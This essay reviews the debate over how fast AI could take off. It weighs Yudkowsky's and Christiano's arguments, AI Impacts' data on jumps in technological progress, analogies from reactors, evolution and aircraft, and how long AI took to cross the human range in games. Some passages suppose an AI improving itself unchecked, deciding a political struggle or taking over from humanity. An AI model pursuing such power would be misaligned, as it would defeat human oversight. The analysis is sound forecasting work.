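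A technology can improve steadily while its usefulness jumps. In an example from AI Impacts, boats improve gradually until one can reach the next island. Yudkowsky sees a similar threshold between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, since only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's shape. A system's incentives may have thresholds too, because an action that is a bad bet at one level of ability can become a good one at a slightly higher level.

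AI Impacts answers with an economic argument. Suppose guns become 100 times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and today's bullets travel at 100 metres a second. Manufacturers will see how much the faster gun is worth and spend up to nearly 100 times as much to make it. The first such gun will therefore be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money will not suddenly jump. The benefits will spread gradually as manufacturing costs fall.

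This is a good reason to doubt that a threshold in ability will produce a sudden jump in profits. It is a weaker reason to doubt a sudden jump in power. AI Impacts acknowledges that the speed of bullets would still jump, and an army that could afford the new guns would have a new weapon however much they cost. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is, because nobody will spend heavily to reach 500 metres a second if everyone believes that nothing special happens there. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and is unsure how well the evidence supports it.

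Human skill might itself be a threshold, since an AI slightly worse than the available workers might find no buyers, while one slightly better could take all their work. AI Impacts replies that workers differ in skill and that AI will compare differently with them from task to task. This reply is stronger when workers' skills vary more. Suppose 1,000 workers have outputs spread evenly between 50 and 150 units a day. An AI that improves from 99 to 101 units overtakes about 20 of them. If all 1,000 produce between 99 and 101 units, the same improvement overtakes everyone.

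Across the whole economy, the first picture is surely closer to the truth. The second could still apply to a narrow job for which employers hire only people of similar ability, and AI research at a few leading companies might be such a job. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important dimension.

### Barriers outside the laboratory

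Even an excellent AI will change little if people aren't allowed to use it. Yudkowsky observes that researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day. If approval then takes a year, an AI that designs it in an hour saves less than a day out of 366. He thinks regulation also accounts for most of the cost of aircraft, medicine and housing. In another of his examples, the company that builds the decisive AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

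Eli Dourado makes a similar case in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. He expects AI to leave housing, energy and transport largely as they are. Land-use rules restrict housing, for example, and better software does not change them. Dourado had once expected the internet to break estate agents' hold on home sales, but it didn't.

Christiano answered Yudkowsky that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky is less hopeful because, he says, the whole developed world rejects open borders even though nobody organised it.

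Very capable AI might find ways around such barriers. Davidson suggests that it could develop methods of testing drugs that are reliable enough to replace human trials. Regulators might then change their rules, or patients might buy the drugs in countries that already allow them. If a modestly capable AI has to wait for approval and a much stronger one does not, regulation widens the gap between their effects, which partly supports Yudkowsky's view that the earlier systems could change little.

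The delay also makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test in advance. Christiano argued that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to, because he thinks regulation would usually stop them. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden leap in income, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as code-writing software or AI companions.

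Most of these barriers limit how AI reaches the public. A company that uses its own model to write code or run experiments needs no approval from a drug regulator or a planning office. Regulation could therefore keep intermediate systems out of hospitals and building sites while AI companies used them internally to speed up AI research.

### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

Yudkowsky's objection to gradual self-improvement comes from nuclear physics. In a reactor, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out. One starting neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on, so the total is

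1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

That comes to 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If *k* is above 1, every generation is larger than the last and the total in the equation grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore says there is a huge gap between a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001. If AI research works like this, a small improvement in design could turn a mediocre self-improver into a runaway one.

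The gap is real, but it takes a long time to open:

| Generations so far | Total neutrons at *k* = 0.999 | Total neutrons at *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

At first, the two reactions are practically identical. When *k* is 1.001, the size of a generation doubles about every 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if each generation lasts a thousandth of a second, and 13 years if each lasts a week. So the speed of the reaction depends on how far *k* rises above 1 and how long each generation lasts, as well as on whether *k* crosses 1 at all.

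To apply this to AI, let *k* be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress produces through AI's own research. One unit of human research then leads to 1/(1 − *k*) units of progress in total. At a *k* of 0.5 the total is two, half of it from AI, which is the crossover point. At 0.9 it is ten. Before *k* reached 1, the point at which the process could sustain itself, the total would pass 100 and then 1,000. Researchers could in principle see that growth.

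Observers would see the signal only if *k* rose slowly enough. With *k* at 0.999, even 1,000 generations produce less than two-thirds of the eventual total. If one new idea took *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 within a single generation, the large multipliers in between would never appear. The signal might also stay inside the laboratory. Yudkowsky points out that the first self-sustaining reactor, in a Chicago squash court, was not quite critical an hour before it became self-sustaining. Earlier nuclear systems had yielded little useful power. An observer in the room could have followed the approach to criticality, but people outside had nothing to notice.

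A generation of AI research would include the time to test an idea, train a system on it and deploy that system. If this takes weeks or months, barely crossing the threshold would not cause an explosion. Christiano argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano that AI will be moving at about the pace of human researchers when it overtakes them. That would also limit the speed at the crossing, unless a sudden insight changes both *k* and the length of a generation at once.

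AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common, but very few grow fast enough and for long enough to dominate the world. It asks for a quantitative model before treating AI as an exception. That is a fair demand, but we can only find the value of *k* for AI research by measuring the research itself, not by inferring it from the rarity of runaway loops.

### Removing the last human

As long as people do part of the research, they could slow the whole process. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work 1,000 times faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/1,000) times as fast as before.

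| Share of work AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The same arithmetic applied to the ten-stage project, but its last human stage was a tenth of the work, while here the human share can shrink to almost nothing before full automation. Going straight from 90% to 100% automation makes the process about 100 times faster. If AI reaches 99.9% first, the final step only doubles the speed.

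Christiano expects the second path, in which people are adding only a little by the time they leave. Yudkowsky says this poorly describes how humans dropped out of playing Go at the highest level, or how horses left road transport, since nobody built a series of cars that needed less and less help from a horse. But he adds that a jump at full automation isn't very relevant to his own view.

Research seems easier to divide than pulling a carriage, and developers have a strong reason to divide it. When AI does 90% of the work in the table, the tenth left to humans takes 99% of the time. Halving the human part nearly doubles the speed of the whole process, while improving the AI part barely changes it. Coey makes a similar point in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He discusses a growth model in which innovation improves every task in the same way, but in practice he expects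 strong economic incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks.

Reducing the human share from 10% to 0.1% takes between six and seven halvings. If each halving takes six months, research speeds up gradually over a little more than three years. If each takes two weeks, the same speedup takes about three months. If the remaining work depends on one ability that AI either has or lacks, there may be no series of halvings.

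People also disagree about how much mixed teams of humans and AI can achieve. In the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, one reader argues that Amdahl's law makes such teams hardly better than AI alone, but that slow takeoff would be likely if this were wrong. Christiano, also replying to the post, says that people and AI will clearly achieve more together than the sum of what each does separately. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that one difference between them, the length of the tasks each can handle, is enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow.

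### Why economic output may miss the stage

Christiano defines slow takeoff in terms of world output, which AI may barely affect until very late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a much larger part that it does not. Even if the AI part grows smoothly, the total hardly changes until the AI part is nearly as large as the rest.

Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI output adds to human output. The table below uses his model, with human output growing by 3% a year. In both columns, year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles.

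| Year | Growth in total output if AI output triples yearly | Growth in total output if AI output rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 23% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 14% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When AI output triples every year, total output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. When AI output rises tenfold every year, total output grows by only 26% over those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, but in the second, a government waiting for unusual growth would have one year of 14% growth as its warning.

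The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year, and Christiano thought it was growing faster than that when he replied. He expected several things to slow that growth, including the time needed to build computers and the difficulty of raising ever larger investments. He had given fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, and now gave it 40–50%. But almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary, and he put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%. Near the boundary, the labels are not very informative. For example, if AI output quadrupled each year, the takeoff would count as fast even though the economy would grow by 36% in the year before it first doubled.

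World output is an even worse guide to AI research, because so few people do it. Christiano says a large share of AI systems might work on improving AI. If half of them did, research could speed up noticeably when AI's total labour equalled that of millions of people, long before it equalled that of billions. Five million extra workers would add less than 0.2% to a world workforce of three billion. They would count for more if weighted by the pay of AI researchers, which Christiano expects to be at least ten times typical wages. Even so, the crossover point in AI research could pass without an obvious change in world output.

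Power can also shift before economic output does. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output accelerated sharply only with the Industrial Revolution. An AI could similarly decide a military or political struggle while it was still too expensive for most businesses, or before they had time to reorganise around it. This is only an analogy, but it shows that output may be a poor guide to who holds power.

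Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until the very end because many processes pull output back towards its trend. Astral Codex Ten remarks that output would probably still work as a measure if someone could put a dollar value on what AIs built for themselves after wiping out humanity. It would then be too late for anyone to use it as a warning.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find an observation that would count in Christiano's favour. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, up from the 3–4% that was normal at the time. Yudkowsky said that if AI's spread through the economy had clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. If no such year occurred, that would be harder to interpret, because AI might be transforming research without yet transforming production.

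Davidson's measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* avoids part of the problem because it does not depend on adoption. Christiano suggests valuing AI research by the eventual worth of its results, as alien accountants observing Earth might. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by that standard, because the value of AI's work would be enormous before ordinary output changed. Human accountants would have to estimate that value without knowing what the research would produce.

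## What do human evolution and the history of technology show?

Yudkowsky's main example of a precursor that changed little is the chimpanzee. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same parts as a human brain and is roughly a third of the size. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, and humans have since built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their environmental impact. If AI follows the same pattern, the last system before the decisive one may be of little use, even if the two are built in much the same way.

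### A small change with large effects

Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains later mastered metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, which none of our ancestors had needed. Yudkowsky reasons that natural selection works by adding genes and cannot have added very many since our ancestors resembled chimpanzees, so a fairly small addition to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life must be enough to open up a huge range of subjects at once. AI developers might come across a similar addition, whether or not less general systems make money in the meantime.

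*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a more cautious version of the argument, in which the gap "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. It compares the mind to a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

Human evolution did include intermediate minds. Yudkowsky mentions *Homo erectus*, which he calls a slightly worse human. The species survived for well over a million years but changed the world little. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's doubts about how much an intermediate system would change the world, but it gives no reason to think that AI would skip the intermediate stage.

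Yudkowsky also uses human history to argue that the stage would be short. In about 10,000 years, humans went from mediocre at improving their own mental systems to barely able to build AI. He calls this an eyeblink in evolutionary time and translates it into a gap of about a month between a mediocre self-improving AI and a great one. One way to arrive at a month is to scale by the roughly six million years since the split from chimpanzees. 10,000 years is about 1/600 of that time, and 1/600 of 50 years of AI research is a month.

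This conversion is doubtful because it measures time on an evolutionary scale. Ten thousand years is short for natural selection, but it is about 400 human generations. Human research time is the better measure as long as people do most of the research.

### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano thinks that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection never favoured usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science, new technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at these things, and we should not be surprised that such changes did not evolve for a long time.

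He adds that natural selection cannot favor a skill because it will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains enormously. As creatures and their surroundings change, a skill that was of little use can quickly become very useful. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so he expects usefulness to improve more steadily. AI Impacts similarly concludes in its survey that selection for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

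Christiano also argues that his explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Let *p* be the chance that evolution would have produced a leap like ours even if intelligence, like other technologies, improves gradually when people work on it. Evolution could have done so because it was selecting for something else. Seeing the leap can then raise the odds that intelligence improves suddenly by a factor of at most 1/*p*, even if sudden improvement would have made the leap certain.

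Someone who starts with a 10% belief in sudden intelligence has odds of 1 to 9. If *p* is one half, the odds can rise to at most 2 to 9, or 18%. If *p* is a tenth, they can rise to at most 10 to 9, or 53%. Yudkowsky replies that explanations devised to excuse an awkward observation often have a low prior probability, which amounts to saying that *p* is small. Neither of them estimates *p*.

Yudkowsky accepts that deliberate selection for generality should change the curve at least somewhat. He also thinks the language models and game-playing programs of 2021 already had a shallow kind of generality, broader in some ways than that of an animal at a similar stage. But he objects that Christiano moves from "AI may develop differently" to "AI will develop smoothly" without showing what the new curve looks like. This objection is fair, because Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump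 without providing much evidence against one.

### Could AI developers miss something just as simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims and doubts both. He assigns a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

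Researchers do overlook important ideas. Ngo's example is neural networks, which the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. AI researchers have the advantage of being able to study humans, but he points out that we still don't understand well how our own intelligence works.

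Developers may also be unable to select directly for what they want. They train a network on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills will carry over to other tasks, as they did with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. If the skills that matter most are by-products of training, AI could repeat evolution's pattern even though its developers are aiming for usefulness. Christiano answers that this can happen to a single system but has not happened to the whole field. Ngo finds that plausible for the past but expects the problem to grow as systems generalise in ways people understand less well.

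On the other hand, Ngo observes that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. An animal must be competent at everything its survival requires, but an AI that does half a job well can still earn money if a person does the rest. Useful intermediate systems are therefore more likely in AI than they were in evolution. Overall, Ngo came to think a very fast takeoff was only slightly more likely.

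### Language and accumulated culture

Humans may owe most of their success to learning from one another. One person with a chimpanzee's upbringing would not invent metallurgy, however good their brain was. AI Impacts suggests that humans may have pulled ahead because innovations such as language made groups much more intelligent, not because individual minds were vastly better.

This doesn't explain why other animals never developed a comparable culture. Ngo thinks chimpanzees already have fairly good general cognitive and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is that natural selection did not directly favour these cultural skills, as Christiano's argument requires. One possible explanation is that language helps only if there is both a speaker and a listener, and speakers can lie. But he isn't confident in this explanation,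 because altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and has evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives.

He gives a 40% chance that cultural skills are of little use until an animal's other skills are good enough. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability *f*, the technique reaches an average of 1/(1 − *f*) people, counting its inventor, before someone gets it wrong. The same formula applies to neutrons in a reactor. The average is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in copying can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group keeps.

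The remaining 15% goes to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without advanced general skills. The last two explanations would both make a rapid gain in AI more likely, because an important ability could become useful or achievable only once several others were in place, even if developers had wanted it all along.

These explanations are hard to test against modern humans. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that culture has been shaping human genetic evolution for roughly ten thousand generations. Human children, for example, are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but that ability may be a result of culture rather than what started it.

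If culture was the decisive change, AI is in a very different position from early humans. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models start with much of what humans took thousands of years to accumulate and cannot gain all of it again in one leap. Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's view, notes in a 2021 follow-up discussion (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues) that AGI will also arrive in a world that already has science and civilisation. He considers this one reason to think AGI might not take over, but not a strong enough one to dismiss the possibility. AI systems could still find a better way to share knowledge than language, since they can copy a learned skill exactly.

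### Ten large jumps in technology

Human evolution is a single case, so AI Impacts looked for more cases in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how it collected about 90 suggestions of developments that might have been discontinuous. Some came from friends, social media and a bounty for good examples, and others from image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for historical data on related measures and left out many suggestions for which they found none.

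AI Impacts' final count, updated in April 2020, covered 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and 15 contained at least one worth more than 100 years. In total, there were 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than 100. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since one event can affect several measures.

Many of these trends were too sparse or irregular to extrapolate with confidence. A researcher therefore called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Five events caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, which were far taller than earlier structures. The ten events in this table caused robust jumps of more than 100 years.

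| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
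| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

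Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. On average, robust jumps of more than 100 years made up 14% of all the progress in a trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are at best an upper limit for technology in general. Anyone who borrows its examples also inherits this bias, a problem raised in a comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*.

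The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was an enormous improvement for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. AI Impacts measured telecommunications by combining how much information a system could carry with how far, and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1840 and 2015.

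Some record-breaking objects were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. But its shells were small, and it could hit only targets the size of a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been possible long before anyone thought it worth building.

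These examples fit a wider pattern in the AI Impacts data, which separates a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance close to its main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Jumps of more than 100 years appeared in 11 of the 16 trends in features and in none of the six trends in performance. Christiano's argument predicts this, since people work hardest on performance. But six trends are very few, and AI Impacts did not choose them at random.

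The study's thresholds also make it less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because a history with few ten-year jumps is compatible with very large sudden gains in a fast-moving field. A jump equal to ten years of progress is modest in a field that doubles once a century, but it is a factor of about 1,000 in one that doubles every year. In the earlier model in which AI's contribution to research doubles every year, an unexpected four-year jump at the crossover would take research from 2 to 17 times the human pace. AI Impacts would not have counted that jump because it is shorter than ten years.

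Progress may also be faster after a jump. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check, but it suggests that an unexpected leap in AI would be a poor reason to expect a pause.

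### Nuclear weapons

Over roughly the thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. One of the first nuclear weapons was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 requires about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' more detailed estimate is about 7,000 years.

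However, AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper to produce, though it calls the evidence weak. To an air force, a bomb's weight mattered much more than its cost, because in 1945 a single aircraft could carry a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city. As in the example of the faster bullets, power can jump without a similar jump in value for money.

Grace lists four things that might explain the jump. Physicists had recently discovered nuclear fission, a new source of energy. The United States spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the first bombs, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. It seems that by the time people realised such weapons were possible, it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale. And a chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material.

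AI differs in at least two of these respects, since companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and people have discussed human-level AI for decades. The other two are less settled. Nobody has shown that AI research has anything like a critical mass, and whether general intelligence is as different from today's AI as fission is from gunpowder is one of the main points in dispute.

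### Aircraft and steam engines

The history of aircraft supports Yudkowsky or Christiano, depending on the period. The Wright brothers built several prototypes before their first powered flight in 1903. As Yudkowsky remarks, these were not prototypes that flew 80% slower. A machine that nearly flew was not much use, so the final step greatly changed what the machine could do.

But the first aeroplane that worked was not much use either. Christiano says in the 2021 discussion that people had to improve it a lot before it mattered, and that this was closely connected with how few people were working on aeroplanes. He expects surprises mainly in fields with little investment. Yudkowsky doubts that money and competitors will remove every surprise, because core research groups often don't work well with more than about 50 people.

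The jump in transatlantic travel speed came 16 years after the first flight. According to Grace, early aeroplanes travelled only hundreds of feet, while a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became steadily faster during those years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean. In 1919, two pilots crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. If the first aeroplane had had the range to cross in 1903, its top speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of ships.

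So range had the same effect as the last missing skill in the earlier research project example. Speed improved much more evenly. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

Intermediate aircraft existed for 16 years and were important in the First World War before they changed ocean travel. The jump in speed was also predictable. Grace makes this point about ballistic missiles, which have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed record would jump once rockets had enough range. For AI, this suggests watching the abilities that are still too weak for it to do a whole job, even if improvements in them have no visible effect yet.

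Steam engines had a much longer intermediate stage. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of British mines by 1712, more than half a century before James Watt's far more efficient design. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, but it was useful enough there for people to keep building and improving it. Christiano expects early AI to follow a similar pattern. The slow pace is a poor guide to AI, however, because engineers had to build each engine separately and could not copy an improvement to thousands of machines overnight.

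### Growth in world output

Growth in the world economy might show how quickly all these technologies together have changed people's lives. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended around the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it, so this acceleration still fits Christiano's rule for a slow takeoff.

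Kokotajlo's two apparent exceptions to the rule rest on very little evidence. The earlier one, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, counts only if output had never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) show growth of only $0.6 billion over the preceding 15,000 years, when a doubling required $1.8 billion. At that rate, a doubling would have taken 45,000 years. But there are no economic records from 10,000 BC, and these figures depend heavily on assumptions about how many people were alive and how they lived.

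Later figures are better but still uncertain. Christiano says he doesn't know how DeLong produced his numbers. AI Impacts also says, in a May 2020 note on its page, that the spreadsheet behind its check was temporarily wrong.

Even perfect data would hardly be enough to establish a rule, because the economy has changed its way of growing perhaps twice since prehistory, with agriculture and with industry. The recent trend doesn't point towards a takeoff of any kind, either. The doubling of economic output that ended in 1995 took 20 years, five more than the one before, and Christiano acknowledged that growth had been slowing for 40 years. He expected the longer pattern of acceleration to return eventually, but a commenter on his post argued that the fastest growth may already have happened.

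### Is AI more like a new machine or a new species?

Bensinger and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the same discussion about whether ordinary technologies are relevant at all. Shah would start from how often new technologies have had sudden, very large effects. If about one in 20 had, he would give AI a 5% chance of doing so and then look for reasons to change that figure. For nuclear weapons, the entirely new physics would have been a good reason to raise it. He saw no equivalent for AI, since he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

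Bensinger thinks Shah's method starts in the wrong place. He argues that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so the harmlessness of the first telescope is almost no evidence about general intelligence. He compares the method to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have the right book because most shops don't sell books. In his view, the effects of AGI depend on how general intelligence works, just as a bomb's power depends on physics.

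Human evolution is the better guide to how much general intelligence can eventually do, because no bridge or ship has had comparable effects. But we can learn more from the history of technology about how people will build it, and whether useful intermediate systems will come first, because technology has investors and customers for half-finished products and natural selection did not.

Ngo gives another reason not to rely too much on other technologies. The computing power available for AI has been growing exponentially, so the effect of a discovery may depend on how late it comes. Suppose performance equals computing power and a new idea triples it. Finding the idea when computing power is 10 units raises performance by 20 units, while finding it at 1,000 units raises performance by 2,000. The two jumps are the same size measured in years of exponential progress, but the later one could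 have a far greater effect on the world.

If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth will smooth out the gaps between discoveries. Ngo's best guess was that AI used to work this way and that new ideas now mostly help researchers make better use of computing power. He was very uncertain, and suggested comparing AI with fields that depend on another resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as DNA sequencing. None of AI Impacts' 38 trends measured progress in DNA sequencing.

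## Has AI so far passed through the human range gradually?

AI has already overtaken people at several tasks, so we can check how long it spent near human level at each. AI Impacts did this for three board games and one image recognition test.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the first complete chess program probably played about as well as a beginner. Chess players are rated on the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. A beginner is rated about 800, and the human record is 2,882. The program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. The other rows of this table come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and two similar studies.

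| Task | AI at beginner level | AI level with or above the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Labelling images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates for chess and draughts are less certain than they look. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AI Impacts elsewhere treats that match as the moment chess programs became superhuman. But winning a six-game match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies partly on a 1956 television demonstration as evidence of beginner-level play. The 1994 date comes from a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill.

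The three-year figure for images has the weakest human comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its "beginner" level from five people who tried the test informally and typically got 19% of the images wrong. Its "expert" level came from the better of two trained annotators, who got 5.1% wrong. Nobody labels images competitively, so a dedicated person might have done better, and AI might have taken longer to surpass them.

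Part of the quick crossing was due to AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimated that AlexNet's improvement equaled three, four or six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on how the error rate is scaled. The estimate was extrapolated from only two earlier years of results.

Chess programs improved at almost the same rate before and after they reached the human level. From 1957 to 2006, the best program's rating rose by an average of 43 points a year. From 2006 to July 2020, the top rating rose by 47 points a year, to 3,558. At that pace, a program needs about eight and a half years to go from the level of the best human to 400 rating points above it, where the human could expect to score only 9% of the game points. Programs were therefore better than people by a modest margin for a long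 period.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Go looks much more sudden if we start from professional players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Programs took decades to reach professional level, but only about 19 months to go from there to beating Ke Jie. AI researchers are professionals, so the 19 months may be the better comparison.

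Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a large break with the trend, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as even stronger evidence of one. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), which he wrote for his research institute, MIRI, points out that AlphaGo Zero was simpler than earlier versions, studied no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Hanson had expected AI progress to depend on many components from many companies, which would stop a single laboratory from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky counts DeepMind's lead as evidence against this view.

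In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage put more weight on hardware and effort. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any earlier Go program. Changing only the hardware moved AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had done the same work 10 or 20 years later, faster computers might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman in one step.

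*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists several other things that had changed within a decade: search methods that could use many processors at once, neural networks from late 2014, cheaper computing and sponsorship by large companies. The result surprised some forecasters much less than others. According to Brundage, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was about a year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, had expected it to take another decade.

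In September 2021, Christiano tried to quantify AlphaGo's jump in strength. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones a weaker player gets as a handicap. He estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, so it roughly matched that rate.

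AlphaGo Zero was well ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs. Christiano first estimated its lead at five or six years, then recalculated using Elo ratings. It was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead. He reduced this to about ten to account for better hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings. Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring strength in handicap stones, because someone might have picked that measure afterwards to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, three years before AlphaGo Zero.

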